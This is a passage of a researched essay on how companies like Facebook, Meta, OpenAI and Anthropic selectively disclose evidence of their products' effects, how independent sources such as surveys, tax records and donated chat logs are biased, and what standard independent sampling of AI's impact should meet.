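The Markup's conclusion that Facebook's method favoured mainstream news over sensationalist sites is partly right. But The New York Times and The Washington Post also rose when sites were ranked by appearances, and stayed ahead of both conservative sites, so that ranking seems to help any publisher that posts many stories a day. The panel was small, and the software counted a post again each time it was still in someone's feed. Still, the panel's ranking by viewers broadly matched Facebook's, and Facebook didn't dispute the analysis. It replied that its report focused on the content that the most people see.

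### The edition that Facebook held back

Two days after Facebook released its August 2021 report, The New York Times revealed that executives had shelved an earlier edition covering January to March. According to the story, which Qatar Tribune republished as *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, the most-viewed link in those months was a news article whose headline suggested that a Covid-19 vaccine had killed a doctor in Florida. Nearly 54 million American accounts viewed it. The medical examiner later found too little evidence to say whether the vaccine had contributed to the death, and far fewer people on Facebook saw that update. A page run by The Epoch Times, a newspaper that has promoted conspiracy theories, ranked 19th among pages, with 81.4 million viewers.

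Facebook executives had debated in internal emails whether the report would cause a public relations problem. The company's spokesperson, Andy Stone, instead said it was shelved because "there were key fixes to the system we wanted to make" (Michigan Public, 2021). He posted a link to the shelved edition the day after the Times story, but Hendrix (2021) notes in *Document* that the link later expired.

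Most of the shelved edition resembled the published one. Most of its top 20 links were to nonpolitical content such as recipes. The published edition also included an Epoch Times link, which 44.2 million accounts had seen. The shelved edition isn't evidence that misinformation filled the average American's feed. But Facebook prepared two similar reports and chose to publish the more flattering one, whose readers had no reason to suspect the other existed.

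In August, Facebook promised to publish a report every quarter, which made it harder to withhold another one because readers would notice a missing edition. Brian Boland, a former vice president at the company, still thought nobody could trust a report that a company had "designed to combat a press narrative".

### A data set without half of America's users

Facebook also gave academics data to analyse for themselves, through a consortium called Social Science One. In February 2020 the consortium's researchers received a data set on web addresses that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, with counts of how many people in each demographic group had viewed, clicked or shared them.

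The data set Facebook gave researchers left out every American user whose political leaning the company couldn't detect, about half of its US users. Data on other countries were unaffected. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, quoting The Washington Post, reports that at least 110 researchers received the flawed data and that dozens of papers relied on it. Facebook admitted the error in September 2021 and apologised by email. It also apologised on a conference call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021).

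Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had found the problem when he compared the data set with the Widely Viewed Content Report and saw that they didn't match. Facebook had published the report partly to improve its image, and it helped an outsider catch a much larger mistake about eighteen months after the researchers got the data.

One affected paper, *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021), had been published two weeks earlier. It had found that older and more conservative Americans were more likely to see links to potential misinformation. The researchers added a note saying that their results covered only the half of American users with a political score. They had worked on Facebook's servers under an agreement and kept no copy of the data. They knew that Facebook had updated the data set before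 they began, but couldn't verify exactly what had changed.

The error also affected an earlier paper on how much the data set exaggerated fake news. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note*. Fake news made up 7% of clicks on Facebook links in December 2018, down from 10% in the flawed data but still above the 2.5% in a representative panel run by the audience-measurement firm Nielsen. The error had made Facebook look worse, which counts against any suspicion that the company left the users out on purpose.

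Allen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, between 7% and 2.5%, to a privacy rule that removed any web address with fewer than 100 public shares. People who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see a real one, so fake stories pass the threshold more often.

The threshold could also make the data show trends that never happened. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examined 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and found nearly identical monthly patterns in very different countries. It attributes this to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which pushed more web addresses past 100 shares in many countries at once. Suppose a thousand articles get 90 shares each, and a change to the feed raises sharing by 20%. Each article now gets 108 shares, so they all enter the data and the recorded total jumps from zero to 108,000. A researcher could easily mistake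 that for a surge of public interest. The paper argues that an apparent Covid-19 spike in early 2020 was mostly the end of a trend that had begun in mid-2019.

### The 2020 election experiments

Outsiders had much more control over the studies that Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran with academics during the 2020 US election. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta couldn't censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the papers' content.

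In one experiment, researchers switched a random selection of consenting Facebook users from the usual algorithm-ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. One hypothesis, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, was that this change would reduce polarization over political issues.

*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. The algorithm strongly influenced what people saw, and liberals and conservatives saw quite different political news. But CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that changing the feed did not sway participants' political attitudes. People with the chronological feed also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which seemed to count in the algorithm's favour.

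Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged that last result. Around the election, Meta had made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to the usual feed to push down untrustworthy sources. The researchers estimated that these changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News. The experiment was running at the time, so its comparison group saw less misinformation than the algorithm would normally have shown.

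Suppose that in a normal month ten of every thousand posts in the algorithmic feed are misinformation, compared with nine in the chronological feed. A 24% cut would lower the algorithmic feed's figure to 7.6. In the experiment, the chronological feed would then appear to expose people to more misinformation, although in most months it exposes them to less. These numbers are invented, and the usual algorithm could either increase or reduce people's exposure to misinformation.

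The researchers stood by their findings, and the experiment does compare the two feeds as Facebook ran them in late 2020. The emergency changes also matter less for the result on political attitudes, although a cleaner comparison feed could have hidden a small effect there too. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) argues that the public should know more about what Meta changed. The academics had the right to publish everything they found, but Meta could still alter the product during their experiment. A dated list of every change to the feed, published with the papers, would have let readers judge the problem themselves.

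### Research that came out through leaks and lawsuits

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal research about Instagram and teenagers that Facebook had not chosen to publish. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied the documents. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that on 11 of the 12 issues in the same research, including loneliness, girls who struggled with the issue more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

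Facebook was right about the denominator, and many people who repeated the figure got it wrong. But Facebook's own staff wrote the misleading slide, and the public could argue about the denominator only because someone leaked the slide.

A more serious case is Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which Meta's scientists worked with Nielsen to study the effects of quitting Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters story. American school districts obtained the documents in a lawsuit against Meta and other platforms. The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Meta called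 off further work and said the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results, while a staff member privately insisted they were valid.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method had failed. In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, Stone called the work a pilot to test whether the design could overcome "expectation effects", which occur when people feel better because they expect to. He said it couldn't, "and that is the reason this study did not continue." According to Fast Company, the school districts' lawsuit alleges that Meta never disclosed the results and lied to Congress about what it knew.

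Expectations can bias studies of quitting Facebook, because participants know they have quit and no placebo is possible. Someone who has read that social media is depressing may report feeling better after quitting, whatever its actual effect. Expectations can also bias favourable testimony, such as a survey answer from someone who expected a chatbot to make them more productive.

Meta had a reasonable case for stopping if it decided before the pilot what would count as failure, but if it decided after seeing the results, this was selective disclosure. A protocol dated before the pilot would help show which happened. Meta could also have published the results alongside its objection to them. The school districts' lawyers were trying to win a case when they chose which documents to quote, so their selection warrants as much caution as Meta's.

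Meta's project with the academics did produce a public study of this kind. Tech Policy Press lists a deactivation experiment, published in May 2024, on how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 election. An important difference is that the academics had the right to publish this study.

### What European law requires

In August 2026, Meta agreed to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits, as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement of lawsuits over harm to young users, subject to court approval. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work.

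The European Union has tried to answer that question with its Digital Services Act. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to things like public health, elections and children. They must also have independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

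The Act also limits companies' freedom to choose their own measures. Since July 2025 platforms have had to record their moderation decisions using a common template, and the first reports in that format were due in early 2026. A regulator can compare how many posts two companies removed, or how often users won an appeal. But the template covers only moderation, and no standard table reports a platform's effects on its users, such as whether it makes them lonelier.

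Audits have a similar limit, because the auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act rather than measuring the harm that the service does. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, though the Act requires the auditor to be independent.

The rules on research access go further because they let outsiders ask their own questions. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data. For other data, they must apply to a national regulator for "vetted researcher" status. European Commission (2025) guidance requires them to belong to a research institution, study risks that the Act covers, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

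The EU system for giving vetted researchers access to platform data opened in October 2025 and has started slowly. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained any data.

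One team applied for TikTok data on the day the system opened and received a rejection about 80 working days later. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of vetted status, independence from commercial interests, data security and the justification for the data and time frames requested. Early applicants had no successful applications to copy, and these problems seem fixable in a second attempt. But a small research group might not have the staff to try again.

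Even researchers whose applications succeed may not get to read what people wrote. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the Act never defines "data", and argues that platforms interpret it narrowly to mean totals they have already compiled and anonymised.

The Commission has done more to enforce the rule on public data. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaking the Act, partly because X had restricted researchers' access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how Republicans in Congress published the decision as proof of European censorship. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). It has also accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. Meta's binding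 commitments of November 2026 concerned how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation, rather than research (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

Companies have withdrawn data access that they had provided voluntarily. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. CrowdTangle covered only public posts and engagement, but outsiders could use it to investigate their own questions. The New York Times used it when reporting on the shelved Facebook report, to find out who had spread the story about the Florida doctor. Six of the top 20 sharers were pages that regularly posted anti-vaccination content, which a ranking of links by number of viewers could not have shown.

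### What carries over to AI

AI usage reports could create false trends in the same way as the 100-share threshold. Anthropic's software drops small clusters of conversations. If the minimum is 50, a topic with 40 conversations in one edition and 60 in the next will seem new, and a reader might connect it with something in the news. Anthropic's plan to raise the minimum could also make other topics disappear from the report. A developer could prevent this confusion by recalculating the previous edition with the new minimum.

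Giglietto caught the error because Facebook had released two sets of figures that should have agreed, which is also a reason for AI developers to publish overlapping statistics. If OpenAI published the share of ChatGPT conversations about health both in a usage report and in a data set for researchers, an outsider could check one against the other without reading any private messages.

Product changes during a study are probably a bigger problem for AI than for online platforms. Developers replace models every few months and can adjust a chatbot's instructions at any time, so a researcher who compares users in March and June may be studying two different products. Outside researchers could ask for a dated record of these changes as a condition of working with a developer.

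The methods that exposed Facebook's omissions mostly depended on posts being public. About 54 million accounts saw a link to the same article about the Florida doctor, so a reporter could read it, look up the medical examiner's findings and trace who had shared it. A chatbot that gave a million people a misleading answer about a vaccine would do so in a million private conversations, each worded a little differently. Outsiders would have no link to rank and no way to count the answers.

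Boutopoulou describes three routes to platform data: collecting public posts automatically, asking users to donate their own records, and setting up an independent body that gives researchers access to what platforms hold. Automatic collection is of little use for chatbots, because users make few of their conversations public. Data donation works for both platforms and chatbots, though donors select themselves. An independent body would suit chatbots best, but the one she and her colleagues propose for Britain doesn't exist yet.

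Vetted access under the Digital Services Act is also meant for data that isn't public, and the EU designated ChatGPT under the Act in August 2026. But if platforms succeed in limiting "data" to totals, researchers will lose more with a chatbot than with Facebook. A table of Facebook's most-viewed links includes the article about the doctor, which anyone can read. The equivalent row for a chatbot might be labelled "questions about vaccines", with no record of the chatbot's answers.

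## What independent evidence exists, and what are its own biases?

Researchers without access to a developer's chat logs can study a chatbot's effects by surveying a cross-section of the public, using tax and payroll records, or asking users for copies of their conversations. These sources depend less on the developer's choices, but they have selection problems of their own.

### Surveys that include people who don't use AI

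The Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues compared with chat logs, covers about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter. Respondents come from Qualtrics's online panel of about 15 million people and earn roughly two dollars per questionnaire. The panel isn't a random sample, so the researchers set quotas for characteristics such as age and income, then weight the answers to match the government's main employment survey. The results also match official figures that weren't used to set the quotas, such as how long people have been in their jobs. This is encouraging, but people who fill in online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with new software.

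The share of employed respondents who used generative AI for work rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service.

Because the survey reaches non-users, it can show how unevenly people doing the same work take up AI. There was no task for which more than 70% of the workers who do it used AI. Knowing which task a worker is doing explains about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it, and knowing which worker it is as well raises that to 44%. Logs can't show this, since they contain only people who adopted the product. They also count conversations instead of workers, and Bick and colleagues express the consequence as a formula:

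a task's share of chats = (how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats needed each time) / all chats

Suppose debugging and lesson planning are equally common, and half the people who do each task use AI for it. If debugging takes eight chats and a lesson plan takes one, debugging will make up eight of every nine chats about the two tasks. A reader of the logs could easily and wrongly conclude that AI has spread much further among programmers than among teachers.

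The survey and the logs agree only weakly about which tasks people use AI for. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the survey's correlation is 0.11 with OpenAI's data, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. The companies' data also agree weakly with each other, with a highest correlation of 0.38 between any two. When Bick and colleagues grouped the 332 tasks into 37 broader ones, the survey's correlation with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's data rose to 0.54. The choice of source matters less for broad questions, such as whether people use AI more for writing or for repairs.

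The survey may also be wrong where it differs from the logs. It shows each worker only ten tasks typical of their occupation, so it misses anything else they do with AI. Some results for small groups are odd. For example, 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers reportedly use AI at work, but only 8% of receptionists do. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers with more autonomy find it easier to adopt AI. That may partly explain these results, but an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included in their comparisons, and a figure of 49% from 20 people could be off by 22 points either way. Some respondents may also have answered without reading the questions, despite the researchers' checks for poor answers.

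Independent surveys of time saved also rely on respondents' estimates, as OpenAI's survey of its business customers did. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that AI saved 2.2% of work hours by the second quarter of 2026, and calls such figures "inherently approximate". That is 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. If the average includes workers who didn't use AI, the 39% who had used it for work that week would have saved about 27 minutes a day each, compared with the 40 to 60 minutes that OpenAI reported per active day. The lower figure is probably a better guide to American workers in general, because OpenAI surveyed only its own customers.

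Surveys with different respondents can also produce very different headline results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Businesses | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
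| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firms use AI | 78% |

All three could be accurate. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of workers, and the largest firms use AI most. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

The Census Bureau's figure also depends on the question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. The new question more than doubled the reported share of manufacturers using AI. The Council of Economic Advisers' figure of about 10% came from the old question, so a newspaper that compared it with the 18% would report growth that came partly from the change in wording. Under the new question, use stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May, according to the U.S.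 Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Only about 20,000 of the 200,000 or so businesses surveyed in each round reply, so self-selection can bias this government survey too.

### Opinions about effects

When these surveys cover AI's effects rather than its use, they mostly record what people believe. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, a better method than Qualtrics' quotas. But only 41% of employees in its February survey said that their organisation had adopted AI, so the 65% represents a little over a quarter of all employees. Gallup also surveyed only people who still had jobs, so a worker whose employer had replaced her with software would have dropped out of the sample, much as people who give up on Claude drop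 out of Anthropic's.

The Pew Research Center also uses a randomly recruited panel. Its *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots help or hurt people who turn to them out of loneliness. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that 39% said they mostly hurt and 19% said they mostly help. Pew reports that adults under 30 use chatbots for support more than older people do, yet 49% of them said chatbots hurt lonely people.

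The survey is good evidence of what Americans think about chatbots and loneliness. But most respondents were judging other people's experiences, presumably from news stories and acquaintances, since so few had used a chatbot in this way themselves. That makes the survey weak evidence of whether chatbots make anyone lonelier, though campaigners could easily cite the 39% to show harm.

### Pay and employment records

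*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links workers' survey answers about chatbots to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation that the Danish tax authorities compile, so it doesn't rely on workers to report their own earnings. Late in 2023 and again in 2024, Statistics Denmark, which can write to every Dane's official digital mailbox, invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers, to take the survey. About 25,000 completed it each time.

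They compared the change in chatbot users' pay since ChatGPT's release with the change in similar non-users' pay, a method called difference-in-differences. If users went from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner a month while non-users went from 38,000 to 40,000, users would still earn more, but both groups' pay would have risen by 2,000 kroner, so the estimated effect would be zero. The real estimates were also close to zero. Two years after the release, the data rule out average effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported large gains in productivity.

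In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied a company version and trained their staff, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet employment and wage bills changed no differently there than at other workplaces. The workers may have overestimated their savings, as METR's programmers did. Or they may have saved the time and used it to do more work, since 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time on other tasks. Pay records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

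About 22% of the invited workers answered, so self-selection could have distorted the results. Humlum and Vestergaard tested for this by randomly varying the reward for taking part. If reluctant people, who need a bigger reward, had different experiences with chatbots, the results would have differed between the reward groups, but they did not. Although the test doesn't cover people whom no reward would persuade, it is a much stronger check than matching a sample's age and gender to the population's.

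The study has other gaps. Its pay data end in December 2024, before most workers had AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own. The pay registers cover only employees, so they leave out a freelance translator who lost clients to ChatGPT. And comparing users with non-users can't detect a change that affects both equally. If chatbots cut every copywriter's pay by 10%, the estimate would still be zero.

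Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had declined in Denmark, as it had in the United States. Workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not account for the Danish decline, which suggests another cause. Records from the American payroll company ADP cover a later period, but they don't show which firms had adopted AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them in *No Widespread Displacement* to follow workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. This left the exposed group 19% behind, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

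Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and list several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, although nobody chose them to support a claim about AI. The study also relies partly on a developer's data. It finds that jobs declined mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of assisting people, and it identifies those occupations from Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations.

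Another way to study job losses is to ask employers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on extra questions in the Census Bureau's business survey, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their number of employees. This is a share of firms, so a company that cuts 5,000 jobs counts the same as a bakery that cuts one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were mainly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not think of it as a reduction caused by AI.

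### Conversations that anyone can read

Public collections of conversations show what a chatbot said, which surveys and payroll records don't, so a researcher who doubts how a conversation was classified can read it. One of the most widely used is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through the website Hugging Face to anyone who agreed to share their chats.

Researchers disagree about what kind of people contributed to WildChat. Anthropic (2026) says that it leans towards casual and creative use. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with the logs of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that it leans towards highly proficient "power" users. Both can be right, because they compared it with different products. At the start of Hicke and Tomlinson's study period, 62% of Copilot conversations were simple requests for a fact. WildChat looks sophisticated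 compared with that, but casual compared with Claude, which many people use for programming.

Hicke and Tomlinson could measure the difference only because Tomlinson works at Microsoft and Hicke was an intern there. Outsiders can't tell how unusual a public collection is without a company's private logs to compare it with.

A bigger problem with WildChat is that its later traffic shoots up, mainly because of what look like automated programs sending identical templates for jobs such as translation. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) used 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat running to July 2025. They found that translation was the most common category and that most conversations were about work, whereas OpenAI reported that over 70% of ChatGPT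 use was not. If some of the automated programs ran in Australia, these findings may partly reflect their traffic. Ma and colleagues also counted academic requests as work, while OpenAI's categories probably count most homework as non-work.

People who use WildChat agree to share a conversation before they know how it will go. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead collected 142,808 conversations that people had chosen to publish afterwards, through the "share" links that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity offer. Yan and colleagues argue that this gives a truer picture, because people behave naturally when they don't expect an audience. That is a real advantage, but the decision to share then depends on how the conversation went. Someone who got a brilliant or ridiculous answer may post it, while someone who asked about a rash or a failing marriage probably won't.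 OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, as one would expect if people don't publish chats that embarrass them.

Yan and colleagues found the links through the Internet Archive, which saves only some web pages, so the sample was filtered a second time. Only 946 of the conversations came from Claude, compared with 102,740 from ChatGPT. ShareChat is useful for studying things like which websites Perplexity cites, but it can't show how often chatbots give bad advice.

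### Conversations that users donate

Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, recommended that AI companies build tools that let users donate their chat records to researchers, but warned that people with the interest and technical skill to donate may not represent other users. For companion chatbots, whose makers publish little, donations may still be the best source available.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to people in distress. It uses conversations that users donated from Character.AI and Replika, two services where people talk to artificial characters. The researchers discarded very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real life, which reduced the sample from 553 conversations to 145, from 92 people. A few people also dominate the Replika data, where the average conversation ran to 564 messages but the median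 was 30.

Chu and colleagues added 386 conversations from an experiment in which 110 people chatted weekly for four weeks with a bot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When users expressed distress, GPT-4.1 mostly offered advice, while Replika asked questions and responded warmly. As the weeks passed, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set boundaries or told them to seek help elsewhere. Chu and colleagues caution that the platforms' results come from different kinds of people in different settings, so the chatbots alone may not explain the differences.

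The study also shows how an error can make chatbots look worse than they are. Another AI model, Gemini, labelled the replies. When the researchers compared its labels with their own, it had found only about a third of the replies that challenged the user, set a boundary or suggested outside help. The paper acknowledges that its published rates for those replies are therefore too low. The study describes how chatbots behaved but doesn't measure whether users' lives got better or worse.

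### Studies run with the developer

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two related studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. For the first, software searched more than three million conversations for emotional content, and OpenAI surveyed over 4,000 users. The second was an experiment, which can show whether chatbots affect loneliness. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

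The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, so the link may exist because lonely people used ChatGPT more. The randomised comparisons were less clear. Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but less dependent. Nobody was assigned to go without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier.

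OpenAI staff co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent check on the company. But it found that OpenAI's heaviest users were worse off, which is more credible coming from the company than a favourable result would have been.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot gave outsiders more freedom. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude's chat product, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code, all from April and May. The agreements let them publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic and limited the company's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic says it requested corrections only to descriptions of its method.

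But Anthropic decided who could take part. It picked groups it already knew and trusted to cope with "the rough edges of a pilot". It also paid for the analysis and helped the researchers word their questions. Employers' accounts were excluded, and METR's sample covered only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data. People who agree might use Claude Code differently from people who refuse.

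The outside teams never saw a Claude conversation. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the results with the text, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused this. It then removed or rewrote clusters covering 4.28% of conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford (excluding the dropped question) and 2.96% for METR, mainly where they described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic told the researchers why it had changed each cluster, but they couldn't check those reasons against the conversations.

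Stanford's early findings were that in more than half of conversations people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. The arrangement limits these findings because Claude itself classified work as consequential or not, and nobody could check its classifications against the conversations.

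Oxford researchers found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm. This doesn't show that warmth improves anyone's mood, because cheerful users may bring out a warmer Claude. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time. METR had Claude guess how long each task would have taken without AI, and found that such guesses correlated with real times from an earlier study. That correlation doesn't show that the guesses were accurate, though. If Claude guessed double the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and every speed-up would look twice as large. The comparison between older and newer models would still hold if the error was the same for both.

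The questions and conclusions were independent, but the choice of researchers, the reading of the conversations and the final decision on which data to release were not. Anthropic has published the totals that the teams received, so other researchers can at least challenge the teams' interpretations. The three groups may also hope for another round of access, which could make them less critical, though their published work shows no sign of this.

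Anthropic says the pilot was slow by an AI lab's standards and expensive to run, and that both make it hard to expand. It started in February and Anthropic published its account in August, which is fast compared with other routes to company data. Seven months after the EU opened its system for vetted researchers, none of them had received any data.

### Stories collected by critics

Campaigners, journalists and lawyers also publish selected evidence, usually of harm. The Human Line Project, a support group founded in 2025, collects accounts from people who say that chatbots damaged their own or a relative's mental health. People whom a chatbot helped through a difficult time have no reason to contact the project. Neither its accounts nor the roughly 50 cases that The New York Times found can show how common such damage is.

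Some critics' collections can be mistaken for statistics. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, accepts submissions from anyone and relies largely on news reports, so changes in news coverage can look like changes in harm. If chatbots caused 1,000 serious incidents every year, and newspapers covered 2% of them one year and 6% the next, the catalogue would go from 20 incidents to 60, wrongly suggesting that harm had tripled. The catalogue can also understate the total because it misses harms that aren't newsworthy, such as thousands of people each losing £50 to bad tax advice.

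Lawsuits can produce better evidence because the other side gets to answer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in his conversations. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts came from the same logs, and both could be right. A court can read the whole record, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for the freelancer who credits Claude with a diagnosis. But the logs can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. Lawyers also tend to take cases they think they can win, so even many successful lawsuits wouldn't show how common such deaths are.

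But critics' evidence includes people whom the other sources leave out. People who have died can't answer a Pew survey or donate their conversations, and people in psychiatric wards are unlikely to accept an invitation to be interviewed by Claude. For the most severe harms, relatives, reporters and lawyers may be the only people outside the company who see the conversations.

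## What standard should independent sampling of AI's impact meet?

To estimate how many people a chatbot has harmed, researchers need a random sample of its users, and only the developer has a list to draw it from. An outside team therefore needs the developer to agree, before the study starts, to cooperate and to let the team publish whatever it finds.

Opinion polling and drug trials already have rules against most of what could go wrong. A standard for studies of AI's impact could adapt them in nine clauses:

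1. Researchers enter the study in a public register before they collect any data.
2. The sampling frame includes people who stopped using the product and people who never used it.
3. An outside body draws the sample at random.
4. The register entry fixes the main outcomes, including at least one harm and one benefit.
5. Researchers publish the results of every registered study within 90 days of the last answer, even if they abandoned it.
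6. They report how many people they invited, how many answered and whom they excluded.
7. They draw quotes at random, or by a rule they wrote in the register.
8. The developer's payment doesn't depend on the findings.
9. The developer can ask for cuts only to protect privacy or security, and the researchers count the cuts.

Critics should meet the same standard. A campaign group that surveys people about chatbot harm can't sample from a developer's user list, but it can register its questions, sample the general public and publish its response rate.

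### Registering a study

The register lists a developer's studies, whether published or not, so readers can see what share it publishes, as trial registries do for drugs. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025) found that only 4% of AI companies' safety papers dealt with problems that appear after release. That figure is rough because an AI model sorted the papers, and it doesn't show whether the companies do little of this research or do plenty and publish little. A register would help show which is true.

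One workable rule is that a developer must register any study that asks users about their lives or gives them different versions of a product to see how it affects them. It would have to register an analysis of logs only if it wanted to cite the result publicly, and the analysis would have to cover conversations that take place after registration. This would stop a developer from presenting a figure it found in old logs as planned research, but it wouldn't make the developer disclose an unflattering figure that an analyst found by accident.

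### Drawing the sample

Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and 40 give up on it. If 70% of those who stayed and 20% of those who left say it helped them, a survey of current users would give a figure of 70%, but the figure for everyone who tried it is 50%.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, requires members who draw a random sample to describe any part of the target population that the sample couldn't reach. A pollster could comply by admitting that the survey left out former users. The second clause is stricter, because it requires researchers to find those users.

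The developer's list won't be enough to reach former users, since someone who deletes an account may also have had their contact details erased. Researchers would need a second sample from the general public, and would ask everyone in it whether they had ever used a chatbot. This sample would also reach people who are affected by AI without using it, such as a translator whose publisher now uses Claude.

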